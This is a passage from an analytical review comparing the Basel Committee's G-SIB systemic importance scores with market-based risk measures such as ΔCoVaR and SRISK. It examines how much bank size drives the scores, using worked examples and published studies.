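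The ECB economists used dollar ΔCoVaR to measure damage and regressed its logarithm on the score, using 405 annual observations from 2013 to 2018. A 100-point increase in the score was associated with an increase of about 50% in dollar ΔCoVaR. They found no jump in dollar ΔCoVaR at the score where designation would begin, whereas the official surcharge rises from zero to 1% there.

At this rate of growth, the banks at the top would need much more capital and most of the others would need less. With data for the end of 2018, JPMorgan Chase's surcharge would rise from 2.5% to 5.8% of risk-weighted assets, and those of HSBC and Citigroup from 2% to about 3.5%. ING's would fall from 1% to 0.2%. Standard Chartered, UniCredit and Toronto Dominion would have no surcharge, because the study also raises the cut-off from 130 to 150. The average surcharge would fall by only 0.13 percentage points.

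Jiron and colleagues describe the result as an independent reading from investors on where the greatest risks lie, but it is only partly independent of the score. Banks with high G-SIB scores mostly have a high market value, which raises their dollar ΔCoVaR, so some of the relationship would exist even if percentage ΔCoVaR were the same for every bank. The regression also uses logarithms, so it excludes a bank in any year when its tail sensitivity is negative. Both studies used data from roughly the same banks and years. The relationship is probably clear in one and weak in the other more because they used different versions of ΔCoVaR, dollar and percentage, than because of anything investors know about particular banks.

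## Scores compared with SRISK, a measure of capital shortfall

Researchers normally state SRISK in currency, so, like dollar ΔCoVaR, it should agree with the G-SIB score better than a percentage measure does. Some of that agreement arises simply because SRISK and the score both grow in proportion to a bank's size.

### Size is built into SRISK

The role of size is easier to see if one rewrites the SRISK formula in terms of a bank's total assets, A. Let e be the share of those assets that equity funds, at market value, and let L be the fraction of its equity value that the bank would be expected to lose in the market fall. Then

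SRISK = A × [k(1 − eL) − e(1 − L)].

The expression in brackets is the shortfall per euro of assets, meaning the equity the bank would need after the fall minus the equity it would have left. It depends on the bank's leverage and on how strongly its shares follow the market. Size enters only through A, which multiplies the expression in brackets.

Two hypothetical banks are equally leveraged and equally risky, but one is ten times larger than the other. Each would lose half its equity value in the market fall, and k is 8%. Each has a tail sensitivity of 0.25, a median loss of zero and a distressed loss of 10%.

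| | Smaller bank | Larger bank |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets (€bn) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Debt (€bn) | 94 | 940 |
| Equity at market value (€bn) | 6 | 60 |
| Basel size score, end-2024 totals | 9 | 89 |
| SRISK (€bn) | 4.76 | 47.6 |
| ΔCoVaR (percentage points) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ΔCoVaR × equity (€bn) | 0.15 | 1.5 |

After the fall, the smaller bank has equity of 3 and assets of 97. It needs equity of 8% of its assets, or 7.76, so it is short by 4.76. Every amount for the larger bank is ten times as big, and so is its SRISK. ΔCoVaR in percentages is the same for both because it uses only returns, and a 10% loss counts the same at either bank. Multiplying it by the value of the bank's equity, as Jiron and colleagues did, makes the larger bank's figure ten times as big, so it agrees with the size score again.

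Real banks of different sizes may also differ in percentage ΔCoVaR. A large bank may have more links to the rest of the system, and if the index includes the bank, its own losses pull the index down. But Busch and colleagues cite work by Löffler and Raupach, who found cases in which a bank's ΔCoVaR falls when its weight in the index rises.

G-SIB scores and SRISK can be highly correlated even if SRISK contains no information about systemic importance, because both grow with a bank's size. One can think of the G-SIB score as size multiplied by the bank's mix of activities, and of SRISK as size multiplied by its shortfall per euro of assets. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. Suppose that size, mix and shortfall per euro are unrelated to one another, and that size varies twice as much between banks as either of the other two (measured by the standard deviation of the logarithms).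 The logarithms of the score and of SRISK would then have a correlation of 0.8. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.8 in real data should therefore compare it with the correlation that size alone would produce, rather than with zero.

This argument only works for banks that have a capital shortfall. If a bank has enough equity, the expression in brackets is negative, and its SRISK counts as zero however large the bank is. Whether size makes G-SIB scores and SRISK agree therefore depends on how many of the big banks in a sample are short of capital.

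### The indicator weights that SRISK implies

In the Federal Reserve Board working paper *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, Passmore and von Hafften (2017) used SRISK to derive alternative weights for the score's indicators. They combined factor analysis with regression, a method Busch and colleagues later applied to ΔCoVaR.

SRISK gives the highest weights to total exposures and international activity, zero weight to market activities, and slightly negative weights to payments and assets under custody.

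The high weight for total exposures is unsurprising given the SRISK formula. SRISK rises by 8 cents for every extra euro of debt, and debt funds most of a large bank's assets. Regressing SRISK on the indicators therefore partly means regressing debt on them, and total exposures will predict debt well whether or not size makes a failure more damaging.

International activity is more interesting because it also received the largest weight when Busch and colleagues used ΔCoVaR. ΔCoVaR estimates how a bank's distress affects the financial system, while SRISK estimates how a market downturn affects the bank, so their agreement is some evidence that investors associate cross-border business with systemic risk. But international banks' shares tend to follow a broad market index, which may have inflated the ΔCoVaR weight and would raise SRISK too.

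The negative weights make sense for a measure of capital shortfall, though they look odd because they imply that a bank becomes less important to the system when it processes more payments or holds more securities for its clients. Securities under custody belong to the clients, so they add nothing to the bank's own debt, and custody fees raise the value of its equity. Suppose a lender and a custodian each have assets of €400 billion. The lender has equity of €20 billion and would lose half of it in a market fall, while the custodian has equity of €50 billion and would lose 40%. In billions of euros, the lender's SRISK is 0.08 × 380 − 0.92 × 10 = 21.2, and the custodian's is 0.08 × 350 − 0.92 × 30 = 0.4. A regression that compares banks with the same total exposures will then associate custody with a smaller shortfall.

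A negative weight in a G-SIB score, however, would defeat the score's purpose, because a bank could reduce its surcharge by taking over a rival's custody business, which would leave clients with fewer alternatives if the bank failed. This is perhaps the clearest sign that SRISK measures how vulnerable a bank is rather than how much others depend on it.

The choice of weights would matter little in practice because few banks would change surcharge bucket, as with the ΔCoVaR weights. The journal version of the paper, Passmore and von Hafften (2019), omits the weighting analysis and focuses on the level of the surcharges.

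### Market data as a measure of the score's error

In the working paper, Passmore and von Hafften also used market-based valuations of systemic importance to estimate how far the score might be wrong. They assumed that regulators assess systemic importance correctly on average, but with some error for individual banks. To be 95% confident that no G-SIB would escape designation, they lowered the cut-off from 130 to 52.

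If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 78 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 47 points, nearly half the width of a surcharge bucket. Errors that large would make it very hard to tell a bank scoring 120 from one scoring 140, although only the second would be a G-SIB.

In their best estimate, the surcharge for a bank in bucket 1 that makes little use of short-term funding would rise from 1% to 4.75% of risk-weighted assets. Lowering the cut-off adds 1.75 points, and a higher estimate of how likely banks are to fail adds 2. Banks with scores between 52 and 129, which have no surcharge under the Basel rules, would have one of at least 2.25%.

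The error estimate depends on the assumption that a disagreement between the score and market valuations is a mistake in the score. Share prices also reflect a bank's leverage and the riskiness of its business, which the Basel Committee deliberately left out of the score, so some of the 78 points are probably not error. The true error could also be larger than the estimate if the score and share prices are wrong for the same banks.

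### European banks and the 2015 list

*Comparing Different Systemic Risk Measures for European Banking System* (Di Clemente, 2018) ranks 25 listed European banks using daily share returns from January 2004 to January 2015, and compares the results with the FSB's list of November 2015. It uses marginal expected shortfall, the ingredient of SRISK that comes from share prices, but does not compute SRISK itself. It also uses ΔCoVaR and component expected shortfall, which is a bank's marginal expected shortfall multiplied by its share of the sector's market value. Because the study applies the same measure with and without a size weight, it shows how much difference the weight makes.

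Ten of the 25 banks were on the FSB's list, not counting Natixis, whose parent, BPCE, was on it. Ten banks drawn at random would therefore include four G-SIBs on average. The table shows how many G-SIBs were in the top ten by each measure. The crisis period runs from July 2007 to May 2009.

| Measure | Multiplied by market value? | G-SIBs in the top ten, whole period | G-SIBs in the top ten, crisis |
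|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal expected shortfall | No | 6 | 6 |
| ΔCoVaR | No | 7 | 6 |
| Component expected shortfall | Yes | 9 | 8 |

Di Clemente counts eight matches for ΔCoVaR over the whole period, but Lloyds, which is in the ΔCoVaR top ten, was not on the 2015 list.

The improvement from six to nine comes entirely from multiplying by market value, the only difference between the first measure and the third. HSBC, which was in a higher surcharge bucket than any other European bank in 2015, ranks 24th of the 25 banks by marginal expected shortfall and first by component expected shortfall. National Bank of Greece goes from first to 15th. Its shares fell heavily whenever European bank shares did, but it was too small for the FSB to consider it a danger to the global system.

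Di Clemente correctly concludes that component expected shortfall agrees best with the official list. But the study doesn't rank banks by market value alone, so it doesn't show whether the share-price part of the measure contributes to the agreement. The top three banks, HSBC, Santander and BNP Paribas, also had the highest average market values. The Spanish bank BBVA, the only mismatch in the top ten, is also there because of its high market value.

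With only ten places to fill, a difference of one or two matches means little, and the FSB's list is partly a ranking by size. But ranking by marginal expected shortfall alone still yields two more G-SIBs than chance would, so size does not explain all of the agreement.

### Indonesian banks from 2008 to 2019

Evidence on SRISK itself comes from *Modelling Systemically Important Banks vis-à-vis the Basel Prudential Guidelines* (Salim and Daly, 2021). Salim worked at Indonesia's financial regulator, so the study could use confidential supervisory data to calculate a Basel-style score for all of the country's roughly 115 commercial banks. The score follows Indonesia's domestic rules, which give equal weight to size, interconnectedness and complexity, so size counts for a third instead of a fifth as in the G-SIB score. For 27 banks with actively traded shares, the study also calculated CoVaR,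 marginal expected shortfall and SRISK. For SRISK, it set k at 8% and assumed a market fall of 40% over six months.

Salim and Daly's main finding in favour of SRISK is that its ranking is the most stable. On a scale where 1 means that the order never changes, SRISK scored 0.97 and the other two measures each scored 0.80. A regulator would value this stability because a bank needs time to raise capital and cannot follow a requirement that keeps changing.

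The yearly figures suggest less stability. In every year, 18 to 24 of the 27 banks had an SRISK of zero. Banks that stay tied at zero do not change places, which probably accounts for much of the measured stability. Among the banks with a positive SRISK, the order changed a great deal. Six banks held first place over the twelve years, and the leader changed eight times. Bank Pan Indonesia's share of total SRISK was 2% in 2011, 70% in 2012, 22% in 2013 and zero in 2014.

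Large banks can also have an SRISK of zero if they have plenty of capital. Five of the 27 banks were in the regulator's top class by core capital. Three of them, Bank Central Asia, Bank Rakyat Indonesia and Bank Mandiri, had an SRISK of zero in every year from 2009 onwards. By CoVaR, however, Bank Central Asia was the most important bank in the country in each year from 2017 to 2019, with about a fifth of the total. Salim and Daly suggest that strict capital rules may explain why so many banks had no shortfall. If so, capital surcharges weaken the agreement between SRISK and an official score, because a bank with a high score has to hold more equity, which lowers its SRISK but not its score.

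The study's comparison of SRISK with the Basel-style score gives no clear result. The rank correlation for the same year was −1.00 in 2015, −0.50 in 2016 and 0.50 in 2018. With three banks, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so these figures probably come from the three or so banks near the top of both rankings. With so few banks, swapping two of them in one ranking could change the correlation substantially.

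Salim and Daly also report the comparison using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of banks that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For SRISK in 2018 it was 0.33, which they read as SRISK predicting up to 33% of the Basel rankings. A tau of 0.33 means that two-thirds of the pairs are in the same order, compared with half by chance. Their best result, a tau of 0.47 for marginal expected shortfall in 2015, fell to −0.60 the next year and −0.80 the year after. The Basel-style ranking hardly changed over that period, with a tau of at least 0.87 between one year and the next. These reversals are hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that supervisors could use such measures to validate their own rankings.

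### What a size-free comparison would require

The obvious test would be a rank correlation between SRISK and the G-SIB scores of the Basel Committee's global sample, but no such figure is readily available. It would be easy to calculate for the listed banks. On its own it would not be very informative, because both measures depend on bank size, which could account for most of the correlation.

Dividing both the score and SRISK by total exposures, to remove the effect of size, can itself create a correlation between them. Suppose two banks both have a score of 200 and an SRISK of 20, but one has twice the total exposures of the other. After the division, the smaller bank is twice as high on both measures.

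A better method would adjust each measure for size separately. The researcher would calculate SRISK per euro of assets, keeping surpluses as negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. They would regress the score on total exposures and keep the part that size does not predict, much as Busch and colleagues did with the individual indicators. The correlation between these two quantities would show whether banks that are unusually complex, international or hard to replace for their size also tend to have larger shortfalls for their size.

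Even then, a low correlation would be weak evidence against the score. Without size, SRISK depends only on leverage and sensitivity to the market, and the Committee did not set out to measure either. A perfect measure of systemic loss-given-default could have no correlation with shortfall per euro of assets if banks whose failure would do great damage were no more indebted than others.

Busch and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem. A reversed version of marginal expected shortfall would, like ΔCoVaR, measure the effect in the direction from bank to system, as the expected loss on the whole market when a given bank's shares do very badly. Expressed as a percentage, it would not automatically grow with the bank's size.

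## Whether market-based measures are a sound yardstick

The correlation of 0.30 between the G-SIB score and ΔCoVaR is evidence against the score only if ΔCoVaR measures systemic importance well. One way to check this is to see whether the market-based measures agree with one another, since they all draw on the same share prices.

### Different measures pick different firms

*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues, 2011) compares marginal expected shortfall, SRISK and the percentage version of ΔCoVaR for the 94 American financial firms, including insurers, that had a market value above $5 billion in June 2007. For every trading day from 2000 to 2010, it treats the top ten firms by each measure as the systemically important ones.

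On 1,263 of the 2,767 days, or 46%, no firm was in all three top tens. On average, marginal expected shortfall shared 43% of its top ten with ΔCoVaR and 19% with SRISK. SRISK and ΔCoVaR shared only 10%, which is no better than chance, since two lists of ten drawn at random from 94 firms would overlap by about 11%.

SRISK and ΔCoVaR can rank firms very differently, as they did on the last day of 2010. Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase led the SRISK ranking, but none of them was in the top ten by ΔCoVaR. H&R Block, a tax preparation company, ranked first by ΔCoVaR. The dollar version of ΔCoVaR would have ranked it much lower, but only because that version takes market value into account.

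Benoit and colleagues explain the disagreement by writing all three measures in a common mathematical framework. They assume that a firm's shares and the market are linked only through their correlation. Marginal expected shortfall then becomes

marginal expected shortfall = beta × the market's average loss on its worst days,

where beta is the percentage by which the firm's shares tend to move when the market moves by 1%. The market's loss is the same for every firm, so ranking firms by marginal expected shortfall is the same as ranking them by beta. ΔCoVaR instead ranks firms by their correlation with the market, provided that their returns have distributions of the same shape.

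Beta equals the firm's correlation with the market multiplied by the firm's volatility and divided by the market's, so rankings by beta and by correlation can differ even without estimation error. Suppose the market has a daily volatility of 1%. Firm A has a correlation of 0.8 and a volatility of 1.5%, which gives a beta of 1.2. Firm B has a correlation of 0.5 and a volatility of 3%, which gives a beta of 1.5. With normally distributed returns and a 5% tail, marginal expected shortfall is 2.5% for A and 3.1% for B, while ΔCoVaR is 1.3 percentage points for A and 0.8 for B.

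Real returns are less regular, so Benoit and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between firms each of five simple characteristics explained. The table gives averages for 2008–2010.

| Characteristic | Marginal expected shortfall | SRISK | ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 1% | 32% | 1% |
| Liabilities | 4% | 83% | 3% |
| Leverage | 26% | 18% | 7% |
| Beta | 96% | 12% | 33% |
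| Value at risk | 80% | 6% | 25% |
| All five together | 98% | 99% | 44% |

Marginal expected shortfall is thus almost the same as beta. Benoit and colleagues object that using it as a yardstick confuses systemic risk, the danger that the financial system breaks down, with systematic risk, a firm's exposure to movements of the whole market. Bank regulation has had a separate capital charge for market risk since 1996. Betas also tend to rise in downturns, so a capital requirement based on them would tighten when banks could least afford it.

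SRISK mostly follows liabilities, as expected from its formula. Benoit and colleagues conclude that a single characteristic explains most of the variation in all three measures, but for ΔCoVaR this holds only when they follow one firm over time. Their method estimates a firm's tail sensitivity once for the whole period, so its ΔCoVaR has to move in step with its value at risk. When they compare firms on the same day, all five characteristics together leave more than half of the variation in ΔCoVaR unexplained.

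### A riskier bank with a lower ΔCoVaR

Because ΔCoVaR depends on correlation, a bank can lower it by becoming riskier. *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures* (Löffler and Raupach, 2015; journal version 2018) demonstrates this with a simple model of 50 equally large banks. Each bank's return is the sum of a part driven by a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and a part specific to the bank. In this version of the model, losses do not spread between banks.

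In one of their examples, a bank has half the usual exposure to the common factor, and its ΔCoVaR falls by 30.4% when the annual volatility of the bank-specific part of its returns rises from 15% to 25%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the bank's own part (annual) | 15% | 25% |
| Distressed loss minus median loss (daily) | 2.60% | 3.88% |
| Tail sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| ΔCoVaR (percentage points) | 1.62 | 1.13 |
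| Volatility of the whole system (annual) | 19.999% | 20.003% |

The distressed loss grows by half, but the tail sensitivity falls by more than half. Most of the bank's bad days now come from its own troubles, so they are a weaker sign that other banks are doing badly too. The bank's correlation with the system drops from 0.56 to 0.39.

The example is more troubling for ranking banks than for financial stability, because the system becomes only very slightly more volatile. But the perverse effect is not confined to unusual cases. For a bank with average exposure to the common factor, ΔCoVaR falls as the bank's own risk rises whenever

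w ÷ (1 − w) < 1 ÷ (1 + s²),

where w is the bank's share of the system and s is its own volatility divided by that of the common factor. A bank that makes up 10% of the system meets this condition until its own volatility is 2.8 times the factor's. For a bank that makes up a third of the system, the limit is 1. The effect is weaker for banks that are more exposed to the common factor. With one and a half times the usual exposure, the same increase in risk lowers ΔCoVaR by 13%.

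Marginal expected shortfall does not have this defect, since it rises with a bank's own risk in the same model. Löffler and Raupach also built a version in which one bank's losses spread to others. In that version, ΔCoVaR tended to be low for the infectious banks, while some other measures tended to be high. This is a more serious problem for ΔCoVaR, because it is supposed to capture such spillovers.

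Busch and colleagues, who chose ΔCoVaR for their own study, do not think these results rule it out. They argue that Löffler and Raupach study the volatility of a bank and of the system, which relates to the probability of failure, whereas the Basel Committee wants to know the damage if a bank does fail. They also doubt that the results apply to the largest global banks, or that a bank would manage its share-price volatility to lower its ΔCoVaR. Supervisors would in any case raise a bank's other capital requirements if it took more risk.

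The point about incentives is reasonable, but it concerns using ΔCoVaR to set capital requirements. If a yardstick is wrong, it is wrong whether or not anyone tries to manipulate it. The argument about damage counts against ΔCoVaR. In the example, the bank's size and its links to other banks don't change, so the damage from its failure shouldn't either, yet its ΔCoVaR falls by almost a third. The doubt about global banks also looks weak, because the condition is easier to meet when a bank is a small part of the index. For a bank that makes up 1% of the index, ΔCoVaR falls as the bank's own risk rises, until s is almost 10. No bank makes up anywhere near a tenth of the MSCI World, the index that Busch and colleagues used.

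Busch and colleagues' point about size holds up better, but not for the reason they give. They say Löffler and Raupach found that a bank's growth can lower its ΔCoVaR while making the system more volatile. In the linear model, ΔCoVaR falls with size only when the bank's growth makes the system less volatile, which is a sensible result. Beta, not ΔCoVaR, can fall when a bank's growth makes the system more volatile.

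### Estimation error and the search for a common signal

Löffler and Raupach worked from formulas and simulations, so their results assume that the researcher knows the true distribution of returns. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from data. In *Robustness and informativeness of systemic risk measures*, their 2013 slides for a European Banking Authority workshop, they point out that the measures concern extreme losses, such as the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which the data usually do not contain. Researchers therefore estimate the measures from milder losses. According to Central Banking's *Bundesbank paper raises concerns over accuracy of systemic risk measures*, a bank can exploit this gap by taking large tail risks that barely show up in the data.

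For example, a bank might sell insurance against a market fall of more than 30%. Until such a fall happens, the bank collects premiums and its shares may behave much like those of any other bank. Market-based measures estimated before the fall would miss most of the danger. The G-SIB score would reflect some of it, because the contracts would count towards the bank's OTC derivatives.

Market-based measures are also subject to model risk, the risk of error from relying on the wrong statistical model. *The Information in Systemic Risk Rankings* (Nucera, Schwaab and colleagues, 2015) cites work by Danielsson and co-authors on this problem and combines several rankings to reduce it. If each ranking is a common signal plus its own error, combining them should cancel out some of the errors.

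One study ranked 113 listed financial firms in the European Union every month from March 2002 to September 2013 by six measures: SRISK, marginal expected shortfall, ΔCoVaR, value at risk, leverage, and beta multiplied by market value. Most of the rankings agreed only loosely. The median rank correlation was 0.81 between SRISK and leverage, but 0.43 between SRISK and marginal expected shortfall, 0.29 between SRISK and ΔCoVaR, and 0.20 between ΔCoVaR and leverage.

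The economists then calculated the first principal component of the six rankings for each month. On average, it captured about half of their variation. Six unrelated rankings would give about 17%, and six rankings with pairwise correlations of 0.4 would give 50%, so the rankings share a common signal, but not a strong one.

The share also varied over time, from roughly 30% to 70%. It was lowest at the start of 2007, a few months before the financial crisis began, and the rankings were most alike a few months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. In the calm markets of 2006–07, measures based mainly on share prices had diverged from those that also use the book value of debt. The choice of measure thus mattered most shortly before the crisis, when a reliable ranking would have been most valuable. Nucera and colleagues suggest that supervisors could treat such a divergence as a warning sign.

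The combined ranking was more stable than most of the others, though stability alone does not make a ranking accurate. On average, 19.8 of its top 25 firms had also been in the top 25 a year earlier, compared with 14.3 for ΔCoVaR and 14.6 for marginal expected shortfall. A plain average of the six rankings was almost as stable, at 19.5. Beta multiplied by market value was the most stable, at 23, probably because firms' relative sizes change slowly.

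Nucera and colleagues tested the combined ranking against the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If investors expect governments to rescue systemically important banks, insuring those banks' debt should be cheaper. But among 35 banks, the higher-ranked ones tended to have more expensive swaps in about 80% of the months. In countries with sound public finances, higher-ranked banks mostly did have cheaper swaps, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the economists controlled for leverage and size. They argue that a government in financial trouble cannot credibly promise a rescue, which would explain why higher-ranked banks had more expensive swaps in countries such as Greece and Italy. That is plausible, but if both results can be reconciled with the ranking, the test does little to confirm it.

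### Tests against past crises

A more direct test is whether the measures would have identified the right firms before a crisis. In the best-known result, Brownlees and Engle found that by early 2005 SRISK had identified Lehman Brothers and other firms that later got into trouble. Benoit and colleagues show that Lehman's marginal expected shortfall, ΔCoVaR and SRISK all rose around 2006, and that SRISK rose by far the most in relative terms.

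Their other results make the early warning less impressive. Until the beginning of 2007, the top ten firms by SRISK were also the top ten by leverage, measured with the market value of equity, so anyone could have produced the list without estimating how the firms' shares would react to a market crash. The match fell to about 20% in 2008, when correlations between shares rose sharply, but the crisis was already under way by then.

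Modern crises are also hard to use as tests because governments step in. *Back to the future* (Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, 2020) avoided part of this problem by studying eight financial panics before the United States introduced federal deposit insurance. It calculated CoVaR and SRISK from a new set of share prices and balance sheets for New York banks before 1933. Both measures helped identify systemic institutions up to six months before a panic, even after accounting for standard risk measures. Added up over all banks, however, they were "only somewhat effective" at predicting when a crisis would come. An earlier version, *Backtesting systemic risk measures during historical bank runs* (2015), had called the measures "remarkably useful" for alerting regulators.

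The later, more cautious verdict still supports using the measures to rank banks, and the G-SIB score is also meant to rank banks, not to predict when a crisis will happen. This is probably the best evidence that share prices contain information about systemic importance, but it does not show that they contain more of it than the score does. Nobody could calculate a G-SIB score for those banks, because several of its indicators, such as Level 3 assets, did not exist then. New York banks of that era also faced runs by uninsured depositors, so the measures may work less well for a global bank today.

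### The case for using share prices

The argument for market-based measures depends partly on their record, but Busch and colleagues also list other advantages over balance-sheet data. Share prices are available every day, cost little to collect and are easy to compare between banks. They also reflect what investors expect, whereas the G-SIB score describes a bank at the end of the previous year, when it may have temporarily reduced its activities.

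Share prices can also reflect links that no bank reports. Suppose two banks have no contracts with each other but hold the same bonds. If one gets into trouble and has to sell them, their price falls and the other makes a loss. The score includes the amount of each bank's trading securities, but not whether two banks hold the same ones. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider these indirect effects more important than direct exposures.

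Another advantage of market-based measures is that nobody has to decide how the channels combine. The Basel formula adds up its indicators, which can count the same channel twice, and it assumes that doubling an activity always doubles the damage. A measure estimated from returns avoids both problems, but it does not show which channel the risk comes from.

These are good reasons to look at share prices, but some of them matter less for a yardstick. Daily data are most useful for things that change quickly, and banks' roles in processing payments or holding securities for other institutions change slowly. A large jump in a bank's ΔCoVaR within a few months is therefore unlikely to reflect a change in the damage its failure would do. The divergence that Nucera and colleagues found in 2006–07 also suggests that prices can be a poor guide just before a crisis. Finally, if investors expect a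 government to save a bank because regulators consider it too important to fail, its distress may do little harm to other banks' shares, and the bank will look less important than it is.

### What agreement and disagreement could show

A high correlation between the G-SIB score and SRISK may only reflect bank size. In Benoit and colleagues' American sample, liabilities explained 83% of the variation in SRISK, a correlation of about 0.91. In Busch and colleagues' global sample, the G-SIB score had a correlation of 0.87 with its size category. If both figures held in the same sample, and the score and SRISK had nothing in common apart from size, their correlation would still be roughly 0.91 × 0.87 = 0.79. Only a clearly higher correlation would support the score's other categories.

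Noise in the ΔCoVaR estimates may explain part of their weak correlation with G-SIB scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the score were perfectly correlated with a noise-free ΔCoVaR, noise would have to make up 91% of the variation in the estimates to bring the correlation down to 0.30. If noise were that large, using more data should reduce it and raise the correlation, but when Busch and colleagues used all past data instead of three years, the rank correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.20. This result does not support the idea that better estimates would agree closely with the score, though it is not decisive, because older data may describe banks that have since changed.

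The score and the market-based measure may also disagree because they measure different things. This explanation has the most direct support, since the formulas show that two equally important banks can differ in SRISK because of their leverage, or in ΔCoVaR because of how closely their shares follow an index.

The score could still be wrong. *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (2019) uses regulatory data for 119 American and international banks to argue that flaws in the scoring method severely distort how much capital each bank has to hold. A low correlation with ΔCoVaR could therefore partly reflect errors in the score. Researchers could look for these errors by identifying banks that have a low score but rank high on several market-based measures, then checking what happened when such banks got into trouble, as some did in 2023.

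The market-based measures do not agree closely with one another, which makes their disagreement with the G-SIB score much weaker evidence against it. The rank correlation between SRISK and ΔCoVaR was 0.29 among the European firms, and the one between the G-SIB score and ΔCoVaR was 0.28 among global banks. The samples differ, so the similarity of the two figures is partly a coincidence. Still, on these figures, the score agrees with ΔCoVaR about as well as SRISK does, although SRISK uses share prices and the score does not.

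## Whether size dominates the score

People who call the G-SIB score a proxy for size may mean that size predicts the score, that differences in size account for most of the difference between banks' scores, or that size alone would designate the same banks. Size predicts the score well, though interconnectedness predicts it better. Size also accounts for less of the difference between banks' scores than any other category does. A list of the largest banks would probably include around four-fifths of the G-SIBs, but not the two big custodians, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY).

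### How well size predicts the score

*Size is Everything*, a 2017 paper by Irresberger, Bierth and Weiß, found that size was the only significant predictor of whether regulators had designated a bank or insurer as systemically important. The other criteria may still have had an effect, because often only one of several collinear predictors is significant in a regression.

In the Basel Committee's sample, size is a good predictor but not the best one. The table gives the correlations that Busch and colleagues calculated for 2014–18, without the three Chinese banks that distorted their ΔCoVaR results.

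| | Size | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity | Cross-jurisdictional activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-SIB score | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Size | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Interconnectedness | | 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Substitutability | | | 1 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | | | | 1 | 0.61 |

Squaring the correlations in the top row gives the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit on each category would explain: 88% for interconnectedness, 83% for complexity and 76% for size, which ranks third of the five categories. When the three Chinese banks are included, the correlation between size and the score falls to 0.81, the same as for cross-jurisdictional activity, while the correlation for interconnectedness hardly changes, at 0.93.

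A correlation of 0.87 also leaves room for sizeable errors when predicting a bank's score from its size. Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016) collected the indicators of 106 large banks for the end of 2014 in *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, the working paper that became *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring*. The scores had a standard deviation of 107 points, so the typical error would be about 53 points, roughly half the width of a surcharge bucket.

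These correlations are also somewhat inflated, because each category makes up a fifth of the score and so is partly being compared with itself. The standard deviations and correlations in the working paper make it possible to calculate how closely each category follows the average of the other four instead:

| Category | Correlation with the average of the other four |
|---|---|
| Interconnectedness | 0.94 |
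| Complexity | 0.83 |
| Size | 0.82 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.73 |
| Substitutability | 0.67 |

Interconnectedness's lead grows on this stricter comparison. If a single category were to replace the score, and the only goal were to predict the score, interconnectedness would be a better choice than size.

### What the categories have in common

The ten correlations between the five categories in the first table average 0.69, which suggests that a single factor accounts for much of the variation. The first principal component of that table captures about 75% of the variation, compared with 20% if the categories were unrelated.

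That common factor isn't necessarily size. The table shows each category's correlation with the component, calculated from the published correlations with and without the three Chinese banks.

| Category | Without the three banks | All banks |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnectedness | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Size | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Substitutability | 0.78 | 0.77 |
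| Share of variation captured | 75% | 72% |

Interconnectedness is closest to the common factor in both samples. Size ties with complexity for second place in one and is third in the other. The three Chinese banks affect the result because their balance sheets are very large relative to their complex business.

The common factor is plausibly how much business a bank does with other financial firms. A lender that takes household deposits and makes mortgage loans can have very large total exposures without doing much of this business. A bank that trades derivatives, underwrites bonds and borrows from other banks does a lot of it, and usually also scores high on complexity and cross-border activity.

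Part of the difference may be technical, because the interconnectedness category averages three indicators, whose peculiarities partly cancel out, while size has only one indicator. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the substitutability category also averages three indicators and is furthest from the common factor, or tied for furthest. The common factor is still strongly correlated with size, at 0.90. It shares about 81% of its variation with size and 92% with interconnectedness.

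### Where the 67% comes from

The most striking figure in favour of size comes from Busch and colleagues. When they applied their weighting method to the G-SIB score itself, they got a weight of 67% for size, which has a weight of 20% in the score. The regression coefficients were 1.058 for total exposures and 0.218, 0.226 and 0.083 for the three factors. They add up to 1.585, of which 1.058 is 67%.

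A simpler score shows why the number is so high. Suppose a score is half size and half custody business, and that a bank's custody score equals its size score plus an unrelated amount, which may be positive or negative. Then

score = ½ × size + ½ × (size + unrelated amount) = size + ½ × unrelated amount.

The coefficient is 1 for size and ½ for the unrelated amount, so the same method gives size a weight of 67%, although the score's designer gave it 50%. The weight is higher because the method attributes to size the half of the custody score's influence that size could have predicted.

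The study's appendix gives the algebra for converting the regression back into weights on the original indicators. This requires subtracting from the coefficient for total exposures everything that the factors' indicators have in common with total exposures. The indicators are all shares with similar averages, so one would expect each indicator's score to rise roughly one for one with the total exposures score. If each rises exactly one for one, the subtraction leaves about 0.12 of the original 1.058. The weights on all the indicators add up to 1.058, so size would get about 11%. This is too low, partly because the factor analysis dropped some indicators, but much nearer to the true 20%.

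The 67% therefore reflects how well size predicts the other indicators. It also depends somewhat on the sample, falling to 62% when the three Chinese banks are included. Busch and colleagues found a considerably higher weight for size than Passmore and von Hafften did with data for the end of 2014. They suggest that banks' business models may have become more alike, so that the other indicators add less information. If so, the score could become closer to a measure of size without any change in its formula.

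### Which categories account for the differences between scores

A category with a 20% weight can have more or less than a fifth of the influence on how banks rank. If every bank had the same complexity score, for example, that category would add the same number of points to each total and could not affect the order. Benoit and colleagues' main criticism of the Basel method is that it averages categories without first putting them on the same scale, so those that vary most between banks have the most influence.

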